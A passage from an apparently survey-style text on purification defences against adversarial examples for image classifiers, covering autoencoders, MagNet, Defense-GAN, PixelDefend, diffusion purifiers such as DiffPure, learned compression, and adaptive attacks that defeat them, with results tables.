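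The table gives the percentage error rates on attacked digits. Each row is an attacked classifier, and each column is the autoencoder's training data. Without an autoencoder, every classifier got nearly all of these digits wrong.

| Attacked classifier | Attacks on 100-unit network | Attacks on 200-unit network | Attacks on autoencoder-based network | Attacks on convolutional network | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
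|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Autoencoder-based | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| Convolutional | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 15.3 |

This is far better than blur, which left at least 43.5% of the attacked digits misclassified. Accuracy on clean digits also fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Gu and Rigazio write that the autoencoder with noise of 0.1 did almost as well as the ones trained on real attacks. That is generous, since it made two to four times as many errors as an autoencoder trained on attacks against the classifier being defended. On the convolutional network, though, it came close to those trained on attacks against a different classifier.

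### Fooling both networks at once

All of these attacks ignored the autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio then joined each autoencoder to its classifier, treated the pair as one longer network, and computed new adversarial examples for it. The attack worked again, and it needed a smaller change than before. For the convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 without the autoencoder to 0.038 with it. It fell for the other three classifiers too, by between 41% and 56%. (The paper defines distortion as the mean squared pixel change, but a mean square of 0.095 would be a typical change of 0.31 per pixel, which anyone would notice. The figures make more sense as square roots.)

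The autoencoder undid nearly all of the old attacks but made the system easier to attack with new ones. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more "blind spots" with respect to the classification task because it learned to reproduce pixels without any knowledge of that task. The reconstruction loss measures average error on the training images, so it doesn't stop the autoencoder from magnifying a few rare directions that matter to the classifier. If it magnified one such direction by a factor of 2.5, a change of 0.038 in that direction would reach the classifier as 0.095.

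They concluded that a robust network has to be trained as a whole. They proposed penalizing, during the classifier's training, every layer whose output responds strongly to small changes. This raised the distortion needed to fool the convolutional network from 0.095 to 0.106, but it also raised the network's error on clean images from 0.9% to 1.2%. The gain is modest, and the method requires retraining the classifier, which an input transformation is supposed to avoid.

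### MagNet: rejecting what the autoencoder cannot repair

An autoencoder can restore an image only if the attack hasn't changed it too much. Meng and Chen therefore combined a "reformer", an autoencoder that cleans the image, with detectors that reject images too altered to restore. They trained both without adversarial examples.

One type of detector measures the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its rebuilt version, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On digits, the threshold was set so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. The other type compares the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction, much as feature squeezing compares them before and after filtering. The detectors and the reformer complement each other because large perturbations are hard to repair but easy to detect, and small ones are the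 reverse. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, the combination was weakest against medium-sized perturbations but still handled more than 80% of them.

When attackers knew the classifier but not MagNet, three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0%. MagNet raised this to between 92.0% and 99.8% on digits and between 77.5% and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The figures under attack count a rejected image as a success, which is how MagNet scored 100% under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10 while getting only 86.8% of clean images right. Some of the attacks on digits were also very weak. Gradient attacks with budgets of 0.005 and 0.01 left the undefended classifier with 72–97% accuracy.

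Meng and Chen did not claim to stop an attacker who had the autoencoder's weights, and in their own test such an attacker reduced accuracy to about zero. They responded by training eight autoencoders, with a loss term that encourages differences between them, and choosing one at random for each input. Images that fooled one autoencoder almost never fooled another, and accuracy in that case was above 90%. With a random choice, accuracy was 80–82%, about what one would expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight. They call this a "graybox" test because the attacker knows everything about the defence except its learned weights, which is more than the grey-box attacker of Guo and colleagues knows.

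The test does not include an attacker who optimises against several autoencoders at once. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported within months that the defence could be broken.

### How narrow the layer should be

The code must be long enough to represent the picture but short enough to leave out the perturbation. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested different code lengths on images of digits, compressing 784 pixels to between 20 and 331 numbers. They dropped the decoder and gave the code directly to a classifier trained on such codes. Against an attack that limited the perturbation's total length, accuracy averaged over a range of budgets was 27.8% without a defence, 69.1% with 20 numbers, 76.0% with 40, 76.5% with 60 and 76.8% with 80. They conclude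 from a single-step attack computed on a different network that codes longer than 80 numbers keep too much of the perturbation and codes shorter than 40 lose useful features.

Code length mattered less than training, however. Under a single-step attack on the same network design, the best code length gave 51.1% accuracy on average, while a full autoencoder trained on attacked digits gave 95.6%. That autoencoder was trained on the same type of attack, and its accuracy fell to 78.4% when the attack came from a different network.

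Other evidence suggests that narrowness gives little protection by itself. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the width of a narrow layer inside image classifiers, rather than in an autoencoder placed in front of one. Narrowing the layer reduced accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robustness to attacks was low at every width. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has no narrow layer. All its layers keep the picture's full resolution, so it had to rely on the noise Meng and Chen added in training.

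Some defenses still use very short codes for simple images, which have much less detail to lose than photographs. *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) compresses 784-pixel images to 20 numbers to remove attacks on quantum classifiers.

### U-shaped networks and the classifier's features

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, extended the method from digits to ImageNet photographs. They built a convolutional autoencoder with a narrow middle, then added connections that carry fine detail from each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution, a design known as a U-net. Their U-net estimates the perturbation, which the system subtracts from the input, so the network doesn't have to reconstruct the whole image.

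At first they trained both networks to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned and the original image. The training set came from 30,000 photographs, most of the copies carrying single-step or repeated attacks on three classifiers. They then trained the U-net with a different loss:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the cleaned one and f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier. The loss is small when the classifier responds to both images in the same way, even if their pixels differ. Liao and colleagues tried the last convolutional layer ("features") and the raw class scores. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the classifier Inception v3, with attack budgets of 4 and 16 on the 0–255 scale:

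| Defence | Clean | Attack on the same network, 4 | Same network, 16 | Attack on another network, 4 | Another network, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Narrow autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| U-net, feature loss | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| U-net, class-score loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

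With the pixel loss, the narrow autoencoder lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. Its output was about equally far from the original photograph with or without an attack, so nearly all of its error came from its own blurring. The U-net with the same loss kept the detail, and at the larger budget its output was less than half as far from the original as the autoencoder's, but it was almost useless against attacks on the same network.

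Liao and colleagues explain this by error amplification. The U-net removed much of the perturbation, but the classifier amplified the rest from layer to layer, until at the top it was nearly as disruptive as the full attack. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports something similar inside an autoencoder's code. The experimenters knew the exact difference between the codes of the clean and attacked images, so they could erase any share of it. Erasing a quarter brought basically no improvement, and in one test with a small budget, even erasing 80% raised robust accuracy by only 25.9%.

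Training on the classifier's responses largely solved this problem, at least when attackers didn't know about the denoiser. The paper calls attacks on the same network "white-box" but acknowledges in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. The denoiser also worked on image classes missing from its training set, and a denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet. A version of the method won a 2017 competition among 107 teams, scoring 0.953 against the runner-up's 0.924.

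The denoiser trained on class scores left images with more pixel noise than the attack had added. It removed some of the perturbation but added a new one that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer, so it worked more by countering the attack than by restoring the image. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) later attacked it as an ordinary differentiable network.

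*Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) takes its features from a separate network, VGG-16, and argues that this makes the whole defence hard to attack. The argument is weak because the system uses VGG-16 only during training, so an attacker has to fool only the autoencoder and the classifier. Even when attackers didn't know about the defence, it classified at most 38.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an iterative attack.

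### Searching for the nearest natural image

Another way to deal with blind spots is to do without the encoder and search for a natural-looking image close to the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a critic D, which scores images. The two train against each other on clean images:

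min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Here E is the average, over real images x in the first term and over random z in the second. The critic learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to reduce the difference. To clean an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. It takes L gradient steps from each of R random starting points and keeps the best result. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce.

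The number of steps creates the same trade-off as the width of an autoencoder, because a longer search matches the input more closely and eventually starts to match the perturbation too. On digits, under a single-step attack computed on another network with a budget of 0.3, accuracy rose from 80% with 25 steps to 93% with 400, then fell to 91% with 1,600. Clean accuracy rose throughout, from 93% to 99.6%. Restarts mattered even more. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack was 53% with one starting point and 95% with twenty. Cleaning a digit with 200 steps and ten starting points took about two thirds of a second.

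Across several pairs of classifier and attacking network, Defense-GAN correctly classified 88–94% of attacked digits, compared with 46–76% for a MagNet autoencoder. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its accuracy was only 37–59% at the same perturbation budget, but perturbations of that size make the clothing hard even for people to recognise.

Samangouei and colleagues also report 92–99% accuracy on digits against attackers who knew the whole system. For one classifier, accuracy was 98.8% against this informed attacker and 91–93% against attacks computed on other networks. An informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and so should do at least as well, which suggests the informed attack was probably not working properly. They note that it is hard to compute gradients through hundreds of search steps. Later attacks approximated those gradients and did much better.

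PixelDefend, by Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), uses a model that assigns a probability to every image. The model, a PixelCNN, goes through the pixel values in order and predicts each from the ones before it:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Adversarial images usually had a lower probability than clean ones, so PixelDefend looks for the most probable image in which no pixel value differs from the input by more than a set limit. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the picture once and gives each pixel the most probable value within the limit. The limit must be high enough to remove the attack, but if it is too high, every picture turns into the same most probable image.

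On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest tested attack from 0% to 46% at an attack budget of 8, and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The paper's headline improvement from 32% to 70% compares the best rival defence with a version of PixelDefend that also uses an adversarially trained classifier. That version leaves probable-looking images unchanged, using a threshold the experimenters chose with knowledge of the possible attacks.

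Low probability also does not fully explain why attacks work. Song and colleagues found that random noise made images improbable too, but the classifier still got 87% of them right at the same perturbation budget. They tried to attack the full system and failed, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced the system's accuracy to 9%.

Kalaria and colleagues apply a similar search to a denoising autoencoder. They adjust the input in small steps to reduce how much the autoencoder changes it, then use the adjusted input instead of the autoencoder's blurry output. On digits under a repeated attack not designed to counter the defence, this gave 95.1% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the autoencoder's direct output. Later purifiers mostly use diffusion models in place of these image models. The nearest counterpart for text is paraphrasing by a language model.

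### Training the autoencoder against informed attackers

Training a denoising autoencoder on the classifier's features did not remove its blind spots. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) tested a feature-guided denoiser on digits against a repeated attack through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 1.3%. This is evidence against Gu and Rigazio's explanation that the autoencoder had blind spots because it was trained without information about the classification task.

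Their own method leaves the classifier fixed and trains the autoencoder g on attacks against the pair:

min over g: E[ max over δ of loss(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ·D(g(x), x) ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the true class, δ is the perturbation and D measures how much g changes a clean image. This is adversarial training applied to the autoencoder instead of the classifier. The system classified 99.1% of clean digits correctly and 94.8% under the same repeated attack. An adversarially trained classifier got 97.2% right under that attack. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not used in training, the system got 82.7% right and the adversarially trained classifier got 93.0%.

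This suggests that training the autoencoder against attacks on the combined system matters more than giving it the classifier's features. Adversarial training usually has an overhead of 10 to 30 times, according to Li and colleagues, but they argue that the defender only has to do it once, because the autoencoder can then also protect other classifiers for the same kind of image.

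## Diffusion models and learned compression as image cleaners

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. Image generators use one to make new pictures by cleaning up pure noise in many small steps. As a purifier, it works much like a denoising autoencoder, but it can handle every noise level from faint grain to pure static. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed this use, under the name DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

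### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the input x with random noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the number of noise steps t grows. The diffusion model then works back from step t to step 0. At each step it estimates the noise in the current picture and subtracts a little of it, and the standard version also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier receives the final picture. Like a denoising autoencoder, the diffusion model trains on clean pictures with added noise and needs no examples of attacks.

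If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 0.063. At a = 0.9, which is close to the CIFAR-10 setting of Nie and colleagues, √a is 0.949 and the perturbation shrinks to 0.060. The image shrinks by the same factor, so scaling alone doesn't reduce the perturbation relative to the image. The noise matters more because its standard deviation is √0.1 = 0.316, about five times the size of the perturbation.

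Even this much noise doesn't completely hide the attack. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values and the attacker's changes are coordinated, so along their own direction they add up to 0.060 × √3,072, or about 3.3. The noise along that direction is typically only 0.316, so a network sensitive to exactly that pattern would still detect it. DiffPure therefore relies on the denoiser, which is trained to produce realistic pictures and should remove an unnatural pattern along with the noise.

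With too little noise, the denoiser leaves the adversarial perturbation in place. At a = 0.999, the noise is only half the size of the perturbation, and the denoiser removes some faint grain but changes little else. At a = 0.1, the picture keeps 32% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.949, so the denoiser has to guess much of the content and may produce a convincing picture of the wrong animal. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) varied the amount of noise on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, while robust accuracy peaked at 200 noise steps, where a is about 0.66.

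Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, but this doesn't establish whether an individual picture returns to its original. Their second theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one. That limit starts at the length of the perturbation when no noise is added and grows with the noise, so the theorem can't show that purification moves a picture closer to the original.

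### DiffPure's first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacker knew the whole system and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the classifier correctly labeled 70.64% of attacked images and 89.02% of clean ones with DiffPure. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, scored 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, DiffPure scored 40.93% to 44.39% under attack with three classifiers, which was 3 to 8 points better than adversarial training.

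DiffPure also worked against different kinds of attack. Under StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values, it scored 55.0%, while a classifier trained against ordinary per-pixel attacks scored 4.8%.

These figures depended on a shortcut for computing gradients. DiffPure runs its network many times for each image, and ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate results of every run in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

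### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise, and computed gradients directly through the shorter process. They used the repeated gradient attack with 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when gradients came from the adjoint method. AutoAttack, usually the stronger test, reduced it only to 63.60%.

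The drop was larger for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input to preserve content. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. The 75.59% figure came from an attack that computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works on blur and JPEG because their output stays close to the input, but fails here because a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

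Steering also helped the attacker. Without it, GDMP scored 87.70% on clean pictures and 38.44% under attack. With the kind of steering that best preserved the picture's structure, it scored 93.75% on clean pictures and 6.88% under attack. The purifier can't distinguish the attacker's changes from the rest of the input, so it preserves them too.

Lee and Kim also contradicted Nie and colleagues' finding that DiffPure improves an adversarially trained classifier. Under attack, one such classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each picture eight times, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs. It scored lower than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (55.82% against 66.01%) and higher on ImageNet (42.15% against 39.11%). *Keep It Real* points out, however, that they tested it only with the attack that had defeated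 earlier purifiers, and did not design a new one for it.

Later work refined the estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) lowered one from 51.13% to 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 55.96% with 20 attack steps and 48.93% with 200 steps and more averaging.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, computed the exact gradient by saving the picture after each denoising step and recomputing that step when needed. They found errors in earlier programs for this. Some ran the denoiser at slightly different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass because of rounding, and none accounted for the input's effect on the steering. They report that ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%. The starting figure is too high, because in Liu and colleagues' results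 62.11% is the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with extra training, and the ordinary version scored 55.96%.

The missing gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. An attack that leaves the steering out of its gradient calculation therefore has almost no gradient to follow. With the correct gradients, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

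### One purified copy or many

Because DiffPure uses fresh noise each time, the same attacked picture may get the right label once and the wrong one the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing one purification underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the picture. The stricter test counts a picture as correct only if every one of several purified copies gets the right label.

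Requiring every copy of a picture to be classified correctly can lower the measured accuracy a lot. If each copy has a 93% chance of being classified correctly, the chance that all ten copies are is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. A majority vote over the same ten copies would almost always be right. Kassis and colleagues therefore propose the vote as a better way to use a purifier, and report both measures. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The classifiers are two sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers.

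| Evaluation | Classifier | Copies that must be right | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 of 1 | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 of 1 | 46.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 of 20 | 56.0 |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 of 20 | 30.9 |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 of 1 | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 of 1 | 51.1 |
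| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 10 of 10 | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of 10 | 39.5 |

Estimates of accuracy after a single purification have hardly changed since 2023, when Lee and Kim found a figure close to the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues later measured. The lowest figures come from combining the stricter rule with exact gradients. Liu and colleagues already required all 20 copies to be classified correctly, and when Kassis and colleagues repeated that test with exact gradients and the same 20 attack steps, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 30.9%. Correcting the gradients in the attack by Wang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 22.66% to 10.16%.

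On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4 and eight copies, DiffPure's accuracy with a WideResNet was 12.11% when all copies had to be classified correctly and 29.69% with a majority vote. These tests used only 256 images per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

Majority voting failed against coarser perturbations. Kassis and colleagues adapted an attack on image watermarks that smooths its changes over neighbouring pixels, with a different filter at each point. Fine pixel changes tend to get lost in the purifier's noise, but coarse ones survive it, much as they survive blur. Under majority voting, DiffPure and GDMP scored between 0% and 3.13% across ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier. The attack limits its changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, rather than a per-pixel budget, so these scores shouldn't be ranked with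 those in the table.

### Natural images or randomness

Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's robustness to noise that washes out the perturbation and a denoiser that then recovers a clean image. One of their results suggested another cause, the fresh noise added during denoising. When they switched to a denoiser that adds none, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

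Liu and colleagues tested this by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use. They compared a purifier that adds noise both at the start and during denoising with one that adds it only at the start. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the purifier that also adds noise during denoising kept much of its robustness, while the other lost almost all of it. The robustness of the first purifier collapsed only when the attacker knew the denoising noise too. If the starting noise were washing out the attack, the two purifiers shouldn't have differed so much when the attacker knew its values.

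*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) measured how close purified pictures are to the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance of attacked pictures from the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. It also made them less similar to the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity. As a group, purified pictures resembled natural ones more closely than attacked pictures did, but that resemblance did not reliably predict how robust a purifier was.

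They then fixed the random numbers and fed in many slightly different versions of the same picture. The inputs lay about 1.0 from their centre, and the outputs only 0.24 from theirs. With different random numbers, the whole cluster of outputs landed somewhere else. So the purifier shrinks the differences between a clean picture and an attacked one, but it moves both away from the original.

This shrinking gives some protection. Yuezhang and Wei attacked purifiers whose random numbers the attacker knew. With 10 noise steps, differences shrank to 55% of their original size and robust accuracy was 0.1%. With 100 steps, they shrank to 23% and accuracy was 23.7%. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and accuracy was 35.3%. However, the shrinkage figures are for random changes. Changes that resemble natural differences between pictures pass through mostly intact, as in a linear autoencoder.

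Randomness accounts for the rest. At 100 noise steps, accuracy was 71.9% against an attacker who didn't know the random numbers, 59.3% when that attacker averaged gradients over several runs, and 23.7% against an attacker who knew them. Averaging finds a direction that works for the typical run, but its cosine similarity to the best direction for an individual run was only 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match). On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when the attacker knew the random numbers. The 29.5% is probably too high, because the attack used the shortcut of treating the purifier as if it left its input unchanged.

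Yuezhang and Wei call the part due to randomness "gradient masking", meaning that it hides a weakness from the attacker without removing it. That describes the cause fairly, but a defender can draw new random numbers for every picture and keep them secret, so testing against an attacker who knows them is mostly useful for diagnosis. The coarse perturbations of Kassis and colleagues are better evidence against relying on randomness, since they worked on most runs although the attacker knew none of the random numbers.

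Kassis and colleagues also argue that the natural-image explanation fails in principle. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who follows its gradients can make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes this as the attacker changing the denoiser's weights, although in practice the weights stay fixed and the attacker controls the output through the input. The theorem shows the direction of the attack's effect, but not how large the effect will be for a given attack budget.

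### Compression that invents detail

If randomness explained everything, a purifier that always turned the same input into the same output would give no protection. *Keep It Real* tested such purifiers, using learned image compression, in which the training of an autoencoder balances three goals:

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the number of bits in the code, and distortion is the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. Realism measures how closely the rebuilt pictures, taken as a group, resemble natural ones. A model trained only for low distortion tends to blur the leaves of a tree, while one trained for realism draws plausible leaves that may differ from those in the photograph.

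Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, which let the experimenters compare low and high realism within the same network. They also compared Hyperprior with HiFiC, a related model trained for realism. The attackers knew the defence. The table gives a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack tried on each model.

| Model | Budget 4, low realism | Budget 4, high | Budget 8, low | Budget 8, high | Budget 16, low | Budget 16, high |
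|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| MRIC | 26.7 | 39.0 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| CRDR | 16.3 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 4.1 | 8.0 |

JPEG scored 5.2% at the smallest budget and 0.2% at the middle one. *Keep It Real* suggests that realism helps because it keeps the rebuilt image free of artefacts that confuse the classifier, and because the invented detail hides what remains of the perturbation. To check whether gradient masking explained the result, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the compression model and attacked through that, since its gradients are easier to follow. They conclude that gradient masking is not the explanation.

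The results for MRIC and CRDR are good evidence that realism makes these attacks harder, since the low- and high-realism versions share a network. They are weaker evidence of how well the models would withstand a determined attacker, because the attacks normally ran for ten steps, compared with the 200 Lee and Kim used, and MRIC faced only one type of attack. MimicDiffusion also produces realistic images, and it seemed almost unbeatable until someone computed its gradients correctly.

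### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Newer purifiers are designed to remove more of the perturbation without losing content. Liu and colleagues (revised 2025) train the diffusion model on attacks as well as on noise. Because diffusion models are designed to remove Gaussian noise, they sort the values of a perturbation by size and replace each with the Gaussian value of the same rank. This keeps the attacker's pattern but gives its values a Gaussian distribution. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the training raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, a similar purifier's accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

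*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the picture during denoising to keep it within a ring around the input. The outer edge keeps the picture from drifting into another class, and the inner edge keeps it from returning to the attacked version. The paper reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 and calls this a record, 2.07 points above the previous best. That ranking is doubtful because Nie and colleagues had already reported 44.39% for the same attack and budget with one of their classifiers. The implied previous best of 42.16% also nearly matches the 42.15% that Lee and Kim measured, but they used the repeated gradient attack, which was much stronger than AutoAttack against DiffPure.

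NADD's gain in speed is clearer. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 data-centre chip, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round defence.

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a network that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that small perturbations make the network rely on the wrong patches, such as distant ones that have little in common with the missing patch. Their purifier adjusts the input until the relationships between patches look natural again. They report the best results so far on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Like Defense-GAN, the purifier runs an optimisation for each input, which makes it hard to attack properly and its robustness easy to overestimate.

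Such figures are hard to compare across papers. Those in the next table are all for ImageNet with a budget of 4, but the classifiers differ.

| Defence | Attack | Copies that must be right | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacks (Liu and colleagues) | 20 steps, 10 runs averaged | All of 20 | 48.0 |
| NADD (Nguyen and colleagues) | AutoAttack | One copy | 44.2 |
| MRIC, high realism (*Keep It Real*) | 10 steps | One copy, no randomness | 39.0 |
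| Trained on attacks (Liu and colleagues) | 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | All of 20 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure (Kassis and colleagues) | AutoAttack, exact gradients | Majority of 8 | 29.7 |

The first and fourth rows show the same purifier, and the stronger attack alone lowered its score by 12 points, far more than the margin by which NADD set its record. The safest comparisons are between defences that one group tested with the same classifier and attack, such as the purifier of Liu and colleagues before and after its extra training. Testing every purifier against the strongest attack would take a lot of computing time. The 200-step test on 1,024 ImageNet pictures took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics cards.

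## Attacks optimised through the transformation

An attacker who knows the transformation g can optimise a perturbation against the whole system f(g(x)) instead of against the model f alone. Gu and Rigazio attacked their own autoencoders this way in 2014 and found the combined network easier to fool than the network without an autoencoder. Other researchers later attacked most of the well-known image transformations in the same way, and those defences lost much of the accuracy they had shown.

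### One more layer

A neural network is a chain of functions, each working on the numbers that the previous one produced. To compute a gradient, software goes backwards through the chain and multiplies by the derivatives of each function in turn. Putting g in front of f makes the chain one link longer. If J is the table of derivatives that records how much each output pixel of g changes when each input pixel changes, the attacker needs

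∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = Jᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = g(x)

and can then run the usual repeated attack with this gradient.

For blur, J is the same matrix B for every picture. In a linear model with weights w, the score is w · x without blur and w · (Bx) with it, which equals (Bᵀw) · x. The blurred model is therefore just another linear model, with weights Bᵀw. An attacker with a budget of ε per pixel moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so the score moves by

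ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| without blur, and ε · Σᵢ |(Bᵀw)ᵢ| with blur.

Away from the image's edges, the matrix B of a symmetric blur equals its transpose, so Bᵀw is a blurred copy of the weights w. The attacker's best perturbation follows this copy and therefore uses the frequencies that the blur keeps.

Each blurred pixel is an average whose weights add up to 1, so the sum with blur can't exceed the sum without it, and in this model blur never helps the attacker. But blur also weakens the signal that the classifier relies on. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, the attacker has a budget of 0.01, and the blur has weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) along each row. The classifier's weights alternate between 0.03 and −0.01, so they are the sum of a constant 0.01 and an alternating ±0.02. The clean picture scores 1.6, with 0.8 from the constant part and 0.8 from the alternating part, and any score above zero is correct.

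| Situation | Clean score | Effect of the attack | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 1.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 (wrong) |
| Blur, attacker unaware | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (right) |
| Blur, attacker aware | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 (wrong) |

Blur completely stops an attacker who doesn't know about it, because the alternating perturbation averages out. When the attacker optimises through the blur, blurring halves both the clean score and the attack's effect on the score, so the smallest perturbation budget that flips the answer is 0.008 with or without blur. Blur would help here only if the detail it removes mattered more to the attack than to the clean score.

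Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a 3 × 3 averaging filter on a network that reads handwritten digits. The filter undid 80% of the attacks they had computed without it. When they added the filter to the network as an extra layer and computed new attacks, the average perturbation they needed was no larger than for the unfiltered network.

They also tested a linear defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, which keeps only the directions along which the digits vary most. With 25 directions, the best setting, a simple network was nearly three times as hard to fool as with all 784. It was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, and adding the defence to a convolutional network did not help.

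### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

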